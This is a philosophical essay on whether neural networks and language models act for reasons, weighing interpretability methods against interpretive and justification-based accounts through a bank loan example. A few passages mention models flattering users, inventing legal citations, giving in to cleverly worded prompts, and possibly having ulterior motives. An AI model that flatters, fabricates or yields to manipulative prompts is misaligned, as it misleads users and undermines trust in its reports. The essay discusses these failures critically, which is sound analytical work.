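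Meng and colleagues (2022) edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, as someone who believed it was there would. But in later tests of the method, a model with this edit did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the tower's name, so the edit had changed something that only partly behaved like a belief.

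Sparse autoencoders are better suited to an open-ended log, because nobody has to decide in advance which features to look for. When Anthropic applied them to its model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, the largest had 34 million units, and just under half seemed interpretable when Claude itself interpreted them. Chalmers doubts that all of these stand for concepts. One, labelled "sycophancy", is active when the model flatters someone, but a person can flatter without having the concept of flattery. Even the clear cases mostly stand for concepts rather than propositions. He thinks it is not obvious how to extend causal tracing (the method behind the Eiffel Tower edit), probes or autoencoders to goals, so these methods are weakest at finding what is most needed to explain the loan network. Models that write out their reasoning sometimes state goals, but these accounts are often inaccurate.

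### What fixes the content

All of this assumes there is a fact about what an internal state represents. Chalmers divides the leading theories by whether they appeal to information or to use. On an information theory, a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with, so engineers should check which files activate feature 4,112. On a use theory, what a state represents depends on what it makes the system do, so they should intervene on the feature and observe the results. Many believe that neither kind of theory is complete. Information theories work well for perception but badly for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use theories often leave several interpretations open. In the loan network, the feature's only effect is to lower the score, which fits "missed payments", "likely to default" or just "bad".

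Many philosophers also think that content depends partly on a system's surroundings. Suppose a second bank installs an exact copy of the network, but the column that holds missed payments at the first bank holds disputed charges at the second. An applicant with three disputed charges would produce the same activations as an applicant with three missed payments, and the engineers' measurements would be identical. If content depends on surroundings, the feature may well come to represent disputed charges at the second bank. Either way, the explanation "recent missed payments" would mislead that bank's applicants. Chalmers responds that researchers can take the environment into account, or settle for a kind of content that depends only on the inside of the system. The applicant needs them to take the environment into account, because she wants to know which facts about her led to the refusal,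 and she can't learn that from a mechanistic account that covers only the network.

### Neurons as reasons

In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) describe their method as a first step in Chalmers's programme. It treats each neuron in a network as a reason that "speaks for" or against propositions with a calculable strength.

To use the method, they choose a sample of inputs, run the network on each and record how active the neuron is. The resulting list of activations is the neuron's reasons vector. Take a sample of four images, two showing a 3 and two showing an 8. If the neuron has an activation of 1 on each 3 and 0 on each 8, its reasons vector is (1, 1, 0, 0). They begin by giving each image the same probability, here a quarter. They then multiply each image's probability by *e* (about 2.72) raised to the power of the neuron's activation on it, and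 rescale the results so that they add up to 1. In the example, this raises the odds that the image shows a 3 from 1 to 1 up to 2.72 to 1. The strength is defined as:

strength = ½ × ln(odds afterwards ÷ odds beforehand)

The neuron in the example therefore supports "the image shows a 3" with a strength of 0.5. Hornischer and Leitgeb mention a real neuron that supports the same proposition with a strength of 2.36, which multiplies the odds by about 112. If one image in ten shows a 3, the probability rises from 10% to about 93%. A negative strength means the neuron counts against the proposition.

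The real neuron comes from LeNet, a classic network for recognising handwritten digits. They trained it to over 99% accuracy and examined it with a sample of 1,024 images. Strengths were low in the early layers and higher in the later ones. To test whether the strengths corresponded to anything the network used, they took images of a given digit, found the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against that digit, and pushed their activations far in the opposite direction. For every digit except 1, the network then always gave a different answer. Making it give a particular wrong answer was harder, and worked about 60% of the time for most digits.

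They also studied a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, classifying film reviews as positive or negative. By altering the five neurons that pushed most strongly toward a "positive" answer and resetting the five that pushed most strongly against one, they changed 97.9% of the model's correct "positive" answers to "negative". The reverse intervention worked 98.6% of the time. These are large effects from a few neurons, but those neurons were in the last layer, just before the model outputs a word, so the experiment reveals little about how the model came to judge the review.

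Hornischer and Leitgeb then trained a digit-recognition network to have stronger reasons by rewarding it when each output neuron strongly supported the correct digit. It was more accurate than a network with ordinary training on images they had altered to mislead it. With the heavier alteration they report, it was right 44.6% of the time, against 27.1% for the ordinary network. They tried a related method on networks that predicted people's incomes from census data, training them to have equally strong reasons for men and women. The gains in fairness were smaller and depended on the measure.

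### Which sense of "reason" this is

Hornischer and Leitgeb say they mean epistemic reasons, or reasons for believing something, and the mathematics fits this description. The neuron's activity is evidence about the image. Someone who knew that the neuron was active almost only on 3s would have a good reason to believe that an image that activated it showed a 3. In this limited sense, the neuron's activity can be a normative reason for a belief. A neuron's activity in the loan network is not a normative reason for refusing a loan, though it could help support one if it were strong evidence that the applicant would default.

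The method does not identify motivating reasons. The strength of 2.36 describes the neuron's behaviour over the whole sample, so it would be the same whether or not the neuron was active on the image in question. An applicant who was told that a neuron "speaks for default with strength 2.36" would not know whether that neuron had contributed to the decision to refuse her application.

The number does not measure the neuron's influence on the output either. In networks that turn negative sums into zero, engineers could double the activations of a neuron inside the network and halve its outgoing weights without changing any output. But the reasons vector in the example would become (2, 2, 0, 0), and the strength would rise from 0.5 to 1. If a loan officer's reason became twice as strong, it would change what he does in at least some possible cases. The interventions are better evidence of influence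 than the strengths, but they show only that the neurons affect the output. They leave open whether anything in the network functions as a goal, or whether the effect depends on what the neurons represent.

Hornischer and Leitgeb suggest that their training could lead a network to perform well "for the right reasons". The training rewards output neurons that are good evidence of the right answer. That is useful, but Sellars's thermometer would meet the same standard, since its reading is good evidence of the temperature.

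### Whether training rules out responding to norms

If what is missing is a goal or standard, some would say that training can never supply it. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that systems based on optimisation cannot respond to norms. The argument is mainly about language models trained on human feedback. People rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the rankings as a single number called the reward, and developers adjust the language model to increase that reward. Sarma holds that a system governed by a norm must treat some violations as impermissible, not just undesirable, and must be able to stop when it is about to commit one. A reward puts everything on one scale, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh any violation. If accuracy earns 100 points and pleasing the user earns 101, the model will please the user instead of being accurate.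 Sarma also argues that the model can never really stop, because it always goes on to produce the output that scores highest.

The best reply is that this confuses how training shapes a network with what the network does afterwards. When a language model answers a question, it calculates probabilities for the next word. The reward model is no longer running, and the language model need not contain anything that compares rewards. Sarma makes a very similar point in defence of human beings. Evolution selected for fitness, but the creatures it produced act on inherited adaptations and do not calculate fitness, so people can keep to a norm even when doing so reduces their fitness. Training might likewise produce a circuit that blocks a certain kind of output whatever else is at stake. Researchers would have to look inside a network to find out whether it contains such a circuit.

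Sarma also appeals to the failures of actual models, which flatter users, invent legal citations and give in to cleverly worded prompts. These failures suggest that many models have a weak hold on norms. But people also flatter and invent things, and Sarma regards this as a failure to use a capacity they have. Without independent evidence about the mechanism, it is hard to see why the same behaviour should prove that a model lacks that capacity. Sarma's standard is also too high for motivating reasons in general. A loan officer who weighs a good income against missed payments acts for reasons, even though he treats neither as inviolable.

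Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, make the more modest argument that learning from scores "flattens" norms, because a trained network records how strongly considerations count but not which of them defeats which, or why. Suppose the bank adds a box to its form for payments that customers missed because of the bank's own computer failure. A loan officer would ignore such payments. A network that had learned only amounts might still subtract 0.9 for three missed payments and add 0.9 whenever someone ticks the box. The total would be right for an applicant who missed all three payments because of the failure. But an applicant who missed only one for that reason would lose 0.3 and gain 0.9, and so score higher than if he had never missed a payment.

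A network need not work this way. One feature can hold another at zero, so a feature for the bank's error could switch off the missed-payments feature, and neither applicant would lose anything. One consideration would then defeat another rather than merely outweigh it. Baum and colleagues accept that something inside a network may come to track a norm, and that compliant systems "may well result" from training. Their main point is that training on scored behaviour cannot distinguish a network that follows a norm from one that merely matches it in every scored case. If all the bank's test cases involve exactly three missed payments, both versions of the network will pass. Engineers could tell them apart by activating the feature for the bank's error on files with one, two and three missed payments, and checking whether the missed-payments feature drops to zero or the network just adds 0.9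 each time.

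## The view that reasons are ascribed by interpreting behaviour

If Davidson is right, engineers have to look inside a network to find out whether it acted for a reason. Other philosophers think this is the wrong place to look, because to say that someone acted for a reason is to interpret her behaviour in the way that makes best sense of it. People interpret each other this way all the time without examining brains. Dennett, whose work gave philosophers the terms "personal" and "subpersonal", developed the idea into a general theory that also covers machines.

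### The three stances

Dennett describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and our knowledge of the thing's materials. This works for anything but is usually far too laborious. From the design stance, we skip most of the physical detail and rely on what the parts do. For predicting how a chainsaw will behave, for example, a diagram of its moving parts is more useful than a physics textbook. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and expect it to act sensibly on them.

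Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022), uses Dennett's favourite example, a chess computer. An opponent could in principle predict its next move by calculating the flow of electrons or tracing millions of lines of code. It is much easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, then rank the 20 or 30 legal moves and expect one of the best four or so. The same assumptions explain the move afterwards. "It moved the knight because that was the best move available" gives anyone who understands chess what they need to judge the move.

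Dennett counts anything we can usefully predict in this way as an intentional system, and he sees little point in asking whether the computer literally wants to win. For simple things, the stance isn't worth the trouble. *Information That Matters* (2024) contrasts two explanations of why an alarm clock buzzes. One is that a circuit closed between the power source and the buzzer. The other attributes a desire to the owner, not the clock, since it says the clock is there to wake an owner who wants enough time before work.

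A mechanistic account of the loan network belongs mostly to the design stance because it describes what the parts do, although their functions came from training rather than a designer. From the intentional stance, we would say that the network believes the applicant missed three payments, believes that such people often fail to repay, and aims to avoid lending to them. If Dennett is right, "Feature 4,112, −0.9" may be true but is at the wrong level to state a reason, just as a trace of the chess program's code would not explain to the opponent why the knight moved.

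### When beliefs and aims are enough

Zerilli argues that an explanation in terms of beliefs and aims is often all that people need to judge whether an automated decision was justified, provided that the explanation matches how the system behaves. Such an explanation lets someone who already understands a field such as lending or sentencing assess the decision, but he does not claim that it shows the decision to be right.

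He begins by arguing that when a network takes over a person's job, we should presumably hold it to the standards we applied to the person, and we never asked loan officers to explain their decisions by describing their neurons. He then imagines a council that bans tall buildings. The council could publish scans of its members' brains taken during the debate, but residents would learn more from being told that the council wants to protect nearby recreational facilities and believes the ban is necessary.

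A short explanation might still be false, so Zerilli adds a test. If the cited factors were at work, anyone who knows them should be able to predict what the system will do with new inputs. These predictions must be significantly better than chance, and no worse than those we can make from the reasons human decision-makers give.

That standard is hard to apply. Suppose the bank says its network refuses people who have missed payments, and this explanation correctly predicts 85 of the next 100 decisions. If the network refuses 80 of every 100 applicants, anyone could get 80 right by always guessing "refused". Zerilli admits that it may be impossible to measure how well human reasons predict human decisions, so the bank may have no human figure to compare with its 85. The explanation could also predict well on average but be useless to the nurse, if most of the 15 applicants it gets wrong are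 people who move often for work.

On Zerilli's account, a network's beliefs include its inputs and the generalisations it picked up in training. His example is a network that scores prisoners for parole from 80 pieces of information, such as their age and past offences. One of its generalisations might be that prisoners over 21 whose offence rates above 8 on a ten-point scale are high-risk. Anyone who knew the network's main generalisations could predict that it would rate a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence of category 7 as low-risk. A few beliefs can be enough to predict a system's output. Zerilli cites Dressel and Farid's finding that age and number of previous convictions were enough to predict the output of a risk tool that used 137 variables.

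Chalmers wants researchers to find such attitudes in a network's internals, but Zerilli says it doesn't matter whether anything inside corresponds to them, so long as ascribing them helps people predict its behaviour. The aims he ascribes to the parole network are much less detailed than the beliefs. He concedes that it wants little more than to assign risk scores, which comes close to saying that it wants to do what it does. He thinks this is harmless because such a network has no ulterior motives, unlike a corrupt parole officer, who might hold accurate beliefs about risk and still release a friend.

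Zerilli's best example is a network that distinguished wolves from huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that it relied on snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs in its training set had snow. He describes this as a belief that snow indicates a wolf. Snow isn't a property of wolves, so we can dismiss the reason at once, without knowing anything about the network's layers.

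### When people need a deeper account

Zerilli thinks people should ask for a design-level explanation if the intentional one predicts badly, or if engineers have to repair a malfunction. He also suggests that the simpler a system is, the deeper the explanation we should expect, because the workings of a simpler system less closely resemble a decision. The loan network just adds up contributions, so it might be simple enough for this rule to apply, in which case the bank should send the list after all.

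He also asks for more depth when we know a system's reason but cannot tell what to make of it. One medical system associated asthma with recovery from pneumonia. More asthmatic patients recovered because hospitals treated them more aggressively, not because asthma protects against pneumonia. But no one could have found this fact about hospitals by looking more deeply into the network.

The comparison with humans has critics. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) accepts that people often offer justifications that were not their actual reasons, but denies that this excuses doing the same when explaining models. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* disputes the premise that human and automated decisions are equally opaque. Zerilli also wrote when he could treat neural networks as practically impossible to disentangle. Attribution graphs now give researchers a satisfying account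 of at least some outputs, so it is harder to excuse bad explanations by saying that nothing better exists.

### The manager who has to answer for the decision

Zerilli's explanations are for people affected by a decision. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, consider the person who makes the decision with a system's help. In their example, a company's system for ranking job applicants ranks April, a Black woman, low because of her race and gender. If the system also makes the final decision, there may be nobody to blame. The developers could not have foreseen this ranking, and the company bought a system that a trustworthy body had approved. Baum and colleagues therefore want a human, the manager Herbert, to decide.

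Putting Herbert in charge is not enough, because people are responsible only for what they are in a position to know they are doing. Someone who flips a light switch and electrocutes a neighbour because of a freak wiring fault is not to blame for the electrocution. If Herbert simply follows the ranking, he knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her. An explanation could change this even if the system never used her race directly. If it showed that the system relied on her college, hobbies and postcode, Herbert might notice that the college is historically Black.

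Baum and colleagues then suppose that Herbert disagrees with the system. He has read the applications and put April in the top three because of her work experience, excellent grades from Yale and knowledge of a foreign language. The system leaves her out. It may be biased, or it may have detected that people with exactly this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation, Herbert can't tell which, so whatever he decides will be arbitrary. He could go by the system's track record, but it may be no better than his own, and it is hard to establish who would have been the best hire. He and the system usually agree, but the company gains little from a system whose advice he can use only when it matches his own opinion.

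To resolve the disagreement, Herbert needs to know whether he and the system differ about the facts or about what the facts count for. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system might treat the bribe as a point against April, or as cancelling the credit she would otherwise get for her degree. If Herbert is told only that April would have made the shortlist without the bribe, he can't tell which. Engineers could find out by intervening on the system, as they could with the bank's box for its own computer failures, so a mechanistic account may help Herbert.

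Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the system may have no reasons in the ordinary sense. They propose a "functional" notion, on which a motivating reason is information that plays a certain role in determining the output, whether or not anything is aware of it. They also accept that a system might do its task without reasoning, or that its reasoning might be hidden or too complicated for people to grasp. If it doesn't reason, they think researchers can still produce good enough explanations by interpreting its behaviour methodically. For example, researchers could build a simpler system that gives much the same recommendations for similar applicants, and ascribe reasons to the simpler system.

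This proposal conflicts with their earlier claim that a reason explanation should cite the information that actually contributed to the recommendation. Like the analyst's weighted sum for the bank, the simpler system could predict well while relying on different information, perhaps April's hobbies instead of her postcode, and Herbert would then investigate the wrong thing. *Justifiability and AI* similarly objects that users cannot tell from after-the-fact approximations what is happening inside the model. Engineers could check the simpler system against the original by intervening on the original's internals, but the account would then no longer rest on interpreting behaviour alone.

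### Graff's reply

Joris Graff argues against Zerilli and against Baum and colleagues in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025). He sorts accounts of motivating reasons into two families and contends that neither fits the explanations researchers give of black-box models.

One family of views, which includes Davidson's, explains acting for a reason by the agent's causal or dispositional states. Graff objects that motivating reasons involve a normative attitude, and that it is unclear how the states of a black-box model could give rise to one. The loan network's weight of −0.3 disposes it to lower the score of anyone with missed payments, but this doesn't obviously amount to holding missed payments against people. Baum and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the attitude out of their functional notion of a reason. But then all 200 tiny features in the loan network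 may count as reasons, because they too carry information that helps determine the output, and a "reason" in this sense is hardly more than an explanatory reason. Still, Graff's objection doesn't prove that such states can't give rise to the attitude. Someone might hold that taking a fact to count against a person just is having a sufficiently rich set of dispositions, such as a disposition to disregard a missed payment when it turns out to be the bank's fault. The loan network lacks these dispositions, but another network might have them.

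On interpretative views such as Dennett's, a reason explanation has to show the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective. Graff concludes from this that whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer normative "why" questions about the decision-maker accurately, and that the decision-maker must have concerns and beliefs we can recognise.

The wolf example shows how demanding this is. If a person told us that an animal was a wolf because there was snow around it, we could ask why snow should matter, and she might say that wolves live in cold places. For the network, the only answer is that its training photographs of wolves happened to have snow in them. That explains the output but does not show it to be reasonable from any point of view. Applicants ask such questions too. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) observe in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining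 AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people want to know why an outcome is right as well as how a system produced it. The bank's staff could explain why missed payments ought to count against an applicant, but they would be giving their own reasons.

Zerilli could answer that he meant only analogues of beliefs and desires, and that the analogy is justified by the predictions it makes possible. But he also allows that an explanation without psychological vocabulary would do just as well if it were as brief and accurate. Baum and colleagues similarly grant that other kinds of explanation could make Herbert responsible if he interpreted them properly. He could learn that four entries on April's form together lowered her rank, check the company's records, and find that people with those entries do tend to leave. He would then have his own reason for rejecting her, whether or not the system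 had one. So Graff's opponents can accept his suggestion that causal explanations are the better model without losing much of practical value.

Graff thinks the vocabulary matters because talk of reasons creates false expectations and may lead people to rely on a system too much. If Herbert reads that the system rejected April "because applicants like her soon leave", he may assume it considered whether anything would keep her in the job, as a colleague who said this probably would have. It can't have done so if the application form has no question about this. Graff's claim is a prediction about users, and others expect the opposite. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022) cites de Graaf and Malle's argument that people need explanations in everyday psychological terms to judge accurately how far to trust a system. An experiment could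 give two groups of managers the same information, each group in a different vocabulary, and count how often each follows bad recommendations.

### Systems that answer "why"

In the article, Graff writes about a model's reasons for its classifications, and the proposals he criticises concern systems that score prisoners or rank applicants. His argument suits these systems well, since they produce only a number. In his doctoral thesis, *Decision-makers without Reasons* (2026), he extends the conclusion to AI systems in general, holding that neither of the main accounts lets us attribute motivating reasons to them. This wider claim is harder to defend for language models, because they do answer normative "why" questions. A language model might say, if asked why a short address history counts against the nurse, that people who move often are hard to trace.

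Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that such answers are not really explanations, because they do not accurately reflect how the model produced its output. This is a serious objection for anyone who thinks that reasons are causes. For an interpreter in Dennett's style, an accurate answer is one that fits the model's behaviour, so we can check it by changing the case. We could tell the model that the nurse's employer always knows where she is. If the model then stops counting her address history against her, and does the same for other applicants who are easy to trace, its answer was a good guide to its behaviour. If it still recommends refusal and comes up with a new objection, its answer was a poor guide. We cannot settle in advance how often models would pass this test by a general argument about black boxes.

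The requirement for recognisable concerns is a bigger obstacle. A language model told to act as a cautious lender will dwell on an applicant's missed payments, but the same model will dwell on her income if told to act as her advocate. A barrister also argues for whichever side hires her, but we can learn what she cares about by watching her outside court. We could look for concerns that a model similarly keeps across roles. Perhaps it declines to invent a payment record in either one. A model that kept to a few such concerns across thousands of conversations would come close to meeting Graff's requirement, but we could no longer safely assume, as Zerilli does, that it has no ulterior motives.

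The thesis contains a separate argument that would exclude language models however they behaved. Drawing on Wittgenstein, Graff argues that AI systems, now and in the foreseeable future, have no moral reasons because they do not share our "form of life". According to Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff*, the idea is that people learn from each other and hold each other responsible within a moral community, of which AI systems are not fully part. This is close to Fenoglio's position. But the argument is specifically about moral reasons, and it isn't obvious that one must belong to a moral community to move a chess knight for a reason.

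### Choosing between interpretations

If reasons are whatever best makes sense of behaviour, two interpretations that do so equally well may pose a problem. Zerilli discusses a parole model that uses criminal history and age, which both correlate with race, but does not use race itself. Someone might predict its scores accurately by supposing that it marks people down for their race. He calls this explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable, since it picks up a real correlation. But the two interpretations are equally good only for the prisoners the model happened to score. Behaviour is enough to show that the racial interpretation is wrong, because two prisoners of different races with the same age and record will get the same score, which someone relying on that interpretation would not expect.

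Other ties between interpretations are harder to break. The loan network might take 0.5 off the nurse's score because people who move often are hard to trace, or because they lead unsettled lives. The application form asks about neither, so no application could separate the two readings. A mechanistic account would not help, because the network has the same feature and weight on either reading. As with loan history in Taylor's mortgage example, there may be no further fact about which was the network's reason. An interpreter who had to choose would presumably prefer the reading that makes the decision look most sensible, and if the interpreter is the bank, that is likely to be the reading that suits it.

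Mechanisms are more useful when the interpretations disagree about an intermediate step, as with the two ways Claude 3.5 Haiku might get from "Dallas" to "Austin". Suppose a language model recommends refusing the nurse, and its stated reason is that she would be hard to trace. Engineers could look for a feature that represents being hard to trace, check that it is active when the model processes her file, and suppress it. If the recommendation stays the same, the model probably reached it in some other way.

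What the engineers find inside the model is useful even to a strict follower of Dennett, who might object that the beliefs we ascribe were never supposed to be items inside the system. He still wants to predict what the model will do next, and a language model can receive far more files than anyone could test. Two interpretations that agree on every file tested so far may disagree on an untested one. If the engineers find that the recommendation does not depend on whether the nurse is hard to trace, he has good grounds to expect the model to keep refusing people like her even when their employers know where they are, and he can submit such a file to check.

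## The view that justification needs no look inside

A network's reasons are hard to establish, whether they are causes inside it or patterns in its behaviour. In *Justifiability and AI* (April 2026), Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and Julian Savulescu argue that the people affected by a decision do not need them. On their view, an explanation has to supply motivating reasons, which opaque models do not provide. A justification needs only normative reasons, which people can supply by arguing about whether the outcome, or the procedure behind it, is morally acceptable. They conclude that we can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. If so, the bank could defend the refusal without examining its network.

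### Trust without understanding

Researchers still do not fully understand how paracetamol relieves pain, but people have trusted it for decades. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu attribute this kind of trust to clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them. They also think that understanding how something works often fails to address what worries people. For example, if a model predicts when a patient will die, a doctor has to decide whether to tell the patient, and an account of how the model arrived at the date would not help with that decision.

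Understanding an algorithm can also destroy trust in it. They imagine a fully transparent organ-allocation algorithm that weighs all the right factors but also cuts a patient's chance of fair treatment by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Because people can see this rule, they should not trust the algorithm.

The example also shows why transparency is useful, even though it isn't enough for trust. If the same algorithm were opaque, a patient with a red sports car might narrowly miss out on a kidney. The hospital could truthfully say that the other patient needed it slightly more, and neither the hospital nor the patient would find out that the car had affected the decision. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu accept in a footnote that learning how a process works can be enough reason to distrust it.

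### The kidney queue

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu's main example is Tom, who needs a kidney and asks why an algorithm has put him so low in the queue. They would cite considerations such as how badly he needs a transplant, how likely it is to succeed, and how many years of good health he could expect compared with other patients. They add that we may hold that race, ethnicity and religion should never affect the decision, whatever the consequences. The hospital can't show that it respected this principle just by describing Tom's health, because the principle restricts what may influence the queue.

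They then describe an extreme case in which the queue has 100 patients. The first 50 are White, aged 51 to 60 and in poor health, and the last 50 are Black, aged 21 to 30 and in good health. Tom is Black and in position 57. This looks impossible to justify, but they consider the argument that Tom's position would be justifiable, despite the racial pattern, if coin flips had settled everyone's place. They think a lottery might be acceptable for scarce vaccines in an emergency but would ordinarily be the wrong way to allocate organs. They don't decide in general whether a justification should appeal to the procedure, the outcomes or both.

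A fair lottery would put all 50 White patients first less than once in a billion billion billion draws, so Tom should ask for proof that the hospital held one. Treating the sickest first could produce the same queue, and so could treating White patients first. The lottery can justify the queue only if it produced that queue, so a justification that appeals to procedure includes a claim about causes.

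### The judge on appeal

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu compare justifying an algorithm's decision with reviewing a trial. In American federal courts, an appeal judge usually accepts the trial court's findings of fact and asks whether the trial judge made legal errors and gave sound reasons. She does not try to discover what really moved him, which he may not know himself, even if she suspects that he favours the police because he used to be a prosecutor. Similarly, when a judge decides whether "navigable waters" in the Clean Water Act includes wetlands, his wish to protect them makes his argument neither better nor worse.

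That is right about the argument, but two of the three had earlier given a different account of why appeal courts ignore motives. In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) argue that people often don't know their own motives, and that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. They think appeals would work much better if judges could report what actually moved them. They also say that this kind of report is possible for algorithms, at least those simple enough to interpret. They use "motivating reasons" for whatever causally connects an algorithm's inputs to its prediction, a much looser sense than most philosophers use. If they are right, the appeal judge is a good model for dealing with a network only while we can't find out what causes its predictions.

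*Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* describes an argument that human brains are just as inscrutable as AI models, so we should demand no more explanation of a model's legal decisions than the law already demands of a judge's. Critics reply that adequate explanations are based on motivations, and that models have none.

### Whether the criticism applies to circuits and features

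The claim that opaque models yield no motivating reasons rests mainly on the failings of LIME and SHAP, which explain a network with a simpler surrogate model. Babic and Cohen illustrate the problem with an imaginary law school whose network uses applicants' test scores and grade averages. A straight line closely matches the network's decisions for typical applicants, who have test scores near 165. For an applicant with a score of 175, a grade average of about 3.0 is enough according to the line, but the network requires 3.4. A different line would fit her case but misclassify someone else. The school could therefore give two rejected applicants different rules, neither of which rejects them both.

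They compare such methods to a clerk who tries to explain a judge's parole decisions by looking through the morning's cases. The clerk notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, and tells a man who was refused that it was because he lacked one. But the prisoners who got parole may also have all worn blue T-shirts, so a shared feature doesn't establish the judge's reason.

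Unlike the clerk, an engineer can remove the network's internal state that represents the diploma and see whether the decision changes. Some of the criticism still applies to her, because an attribution graph also comes from a fitted approximation and describes only one input. Two applicants may therefore receive different graphs, but that need not be a fault. A loan officer might truthfully refuse one applicant for missed payments and another for a low income. If the two graphs implied different decisions about a third applicant, the engineer could run that application through the network and check the result.

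In a single sentence, *Justifiability and AI* dismisses mechanistic interpretability as misleading, citing the 2023 article as support. But a footnote in that article limits its scope to "LIME and its counterparts", so it gives little reason to reject accounts that researchers have tested by intervention. The stronger argument is that attribution graphs often give researchers no satisfying insight, and a hospital or bank can't wait for better methods before it answers people like Tom. That argument rests on the limits of present tools, so it gets weaker as they improve.

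Even surrogates may help justify decisions. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues against the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen that LIME and SHAP can sometimes help developers check whether a classifier's decisions are morally acceptable. A rough approximation is enough to raise a suspicion, as LIME did when it highlighted the snow behind the wolves. Engineers can then test the suspicion by intervening.

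### How a cause can defeat a justification

The main objection to *Justifiability and AI* is that a causal fact can defeat a justification even though it could not have supplied one. Suppose a woman who missed three payments last year sends identical applications to two banks. Each bank's network gives her a score of −1.2, and each bank refuses her. One feature in the second bank's network responds to combinations of names and postcodes that indicate her ethnicity.

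| Label | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| "recent missed payments" | −1.4 | −0.1 |
| "ethnicity" | 0 | −1.3 |
| "income" | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Tiny features, together | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Total | −1.2 | −1.2 |

Both banks tell her that her missed payments make her a bad risk, and that they ought not to lend to people who probably won't repay. Suppose both claims are true. The banks have then reached the same outcome and have the same sound argument for it. But only the second bank wronged her, because if engineers remove the ethnicity feature from its network, her score rises to +0.1 and she gets the loan.

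A defender of the second bank might say that the applicant lost nothing she was entitled to, since a good lender would also have refused her. That may be true. The ethnicity feature does not make her any more likely to have repaid, so the argument against lending to her is as good as before. But the feature does defeat the bank's claim that it treated her acceptably, because the bank held her ethnicity against her and would have lent to someone else with the same record.

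Babic, Cohen and Savulescu could reply that their view already condemns the second bank. If it lends to other people with three missed payments, it does not really accept the principle stated in its letter, and anyone who compares its decisions can see this. But suppose she is the first applicant with three missed payments. Then there are no decisions to compare, but the bank has still wronged her, and the difference between the two banks lies in what caused their refusals.

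The woman could test the second bank's network without anyone looking inside it. She could send the bank a copy of her application with a different name and postcode, and if it were approved, she would know that one or both had affected the decision. Looking inside becomes more useful when a network infers ethnicity from dozens of entries at once, because nobody can then change the ethnicity on the form without changing other things too. Engineers may still be able to find the network's feature for ethnicity and suppress it.

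It is less clear how large an influence has to be to defeat a justification. If missed payments had contributed −1.3 at the second bank and ethnicity only −0.1, removing the ethnicity feature would have raised the score to −1.1, still too low for a loan. The bank would then have wronged her if ethnicity should never enter into the decision, but not if the wrong consists in losing a loan because of one's ethnicity.

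In another footnote, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu concede that evidence of a bribe would be relevant to an appeal, but they treat this as an extreme exception. The concession damages their view more than they suggest, because the bribe would be relevant even if the trial judge's written opinion were very well reasoned. The quality of the stated reasons therefore can't be all that matters. Appeal courts can usually ignore motives because they can assume that a trial judge was at least trying to apply the law, but we aren't entitled to assume this about a network that was rewarded in training only for accurate predictions.

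Babic and Cohen describe a less exotic case than bribery, in which a racist judge gives Black defendants longer sentences and says each time that the defendant showed no remorse. Lack of remorse may be a good reason for a longer sentence, but he never mentions it when sentencing White defendants. Each sentence has an acceptable justification, so the racism becomes visible only across many cases. Lawyers call a reason like his a pretext. The second bank's letter is similar, except that its staff may sincerely believe what they wrote.

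A false reason is also a bad guide to what to do next. If the woman pays on time for several years and the missed-payments contribution falls to zero, the first bank will score her +0.2 and approve the loan, but the second will score her −1.1 and refuse her again. Babic and Cohen make the same point with two pilots flying one behind the other. The pilot behind needs to know why the one in front actually slowed down. If he hears a different reason, even a good one, he may misjudge what the front pilot will do next and crash into him.

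### Justifying a policy and justifying a decision

A bank might want to justify its policy of using the network, or its decision about one applicant. If its loan officers wrongly refused 800 of every 10,000 applicants and the network wrongly refuses 500, the bank has a good argument for using the network. But that argument gives those 500 people no reason to think their own refusals were correct.

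Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, describes how justifying a policy might also justify the individual decisions made under it. He takes from John Rawls the idea that a procedure is just if it leads to the right outcome often enough, and that a single decision is justified if it results from consistently applying a just procedure. In the standard example, a fair criminal trial can convict an innocent person, and the conviction is mistaken but still justified in this sense.

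This step from policy to decision assumes that the justified procedure caused the decision. If a jury tosses a coin, the court's rules do not justify its verdict, however good they are. The second bank can defend a policy of refusing people who have missed several payments, but that policy did not produce the woman's refusal. A mechanistic account could show that it did not. Such an account could also help the first bank by showing that the missed payments made the difference, as its letter claimed.

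The second bank might say that its policy is to use whichever network makes the fewest mistakes. Her refusal did result from that policy, but whether the policy is just depends on more than the number of mistakes. Buijsman reports Maya Krishnan's view that developers can detect discrimination from the distribution of outcomes, without explaining the model. That often works, but a network could count an ethnicity against people in cities and in their favour in the countryside, and still refuse the same share of each ethnic group overall. Comparing the groups within cities would expose the problem, but only if someone thought to do it.

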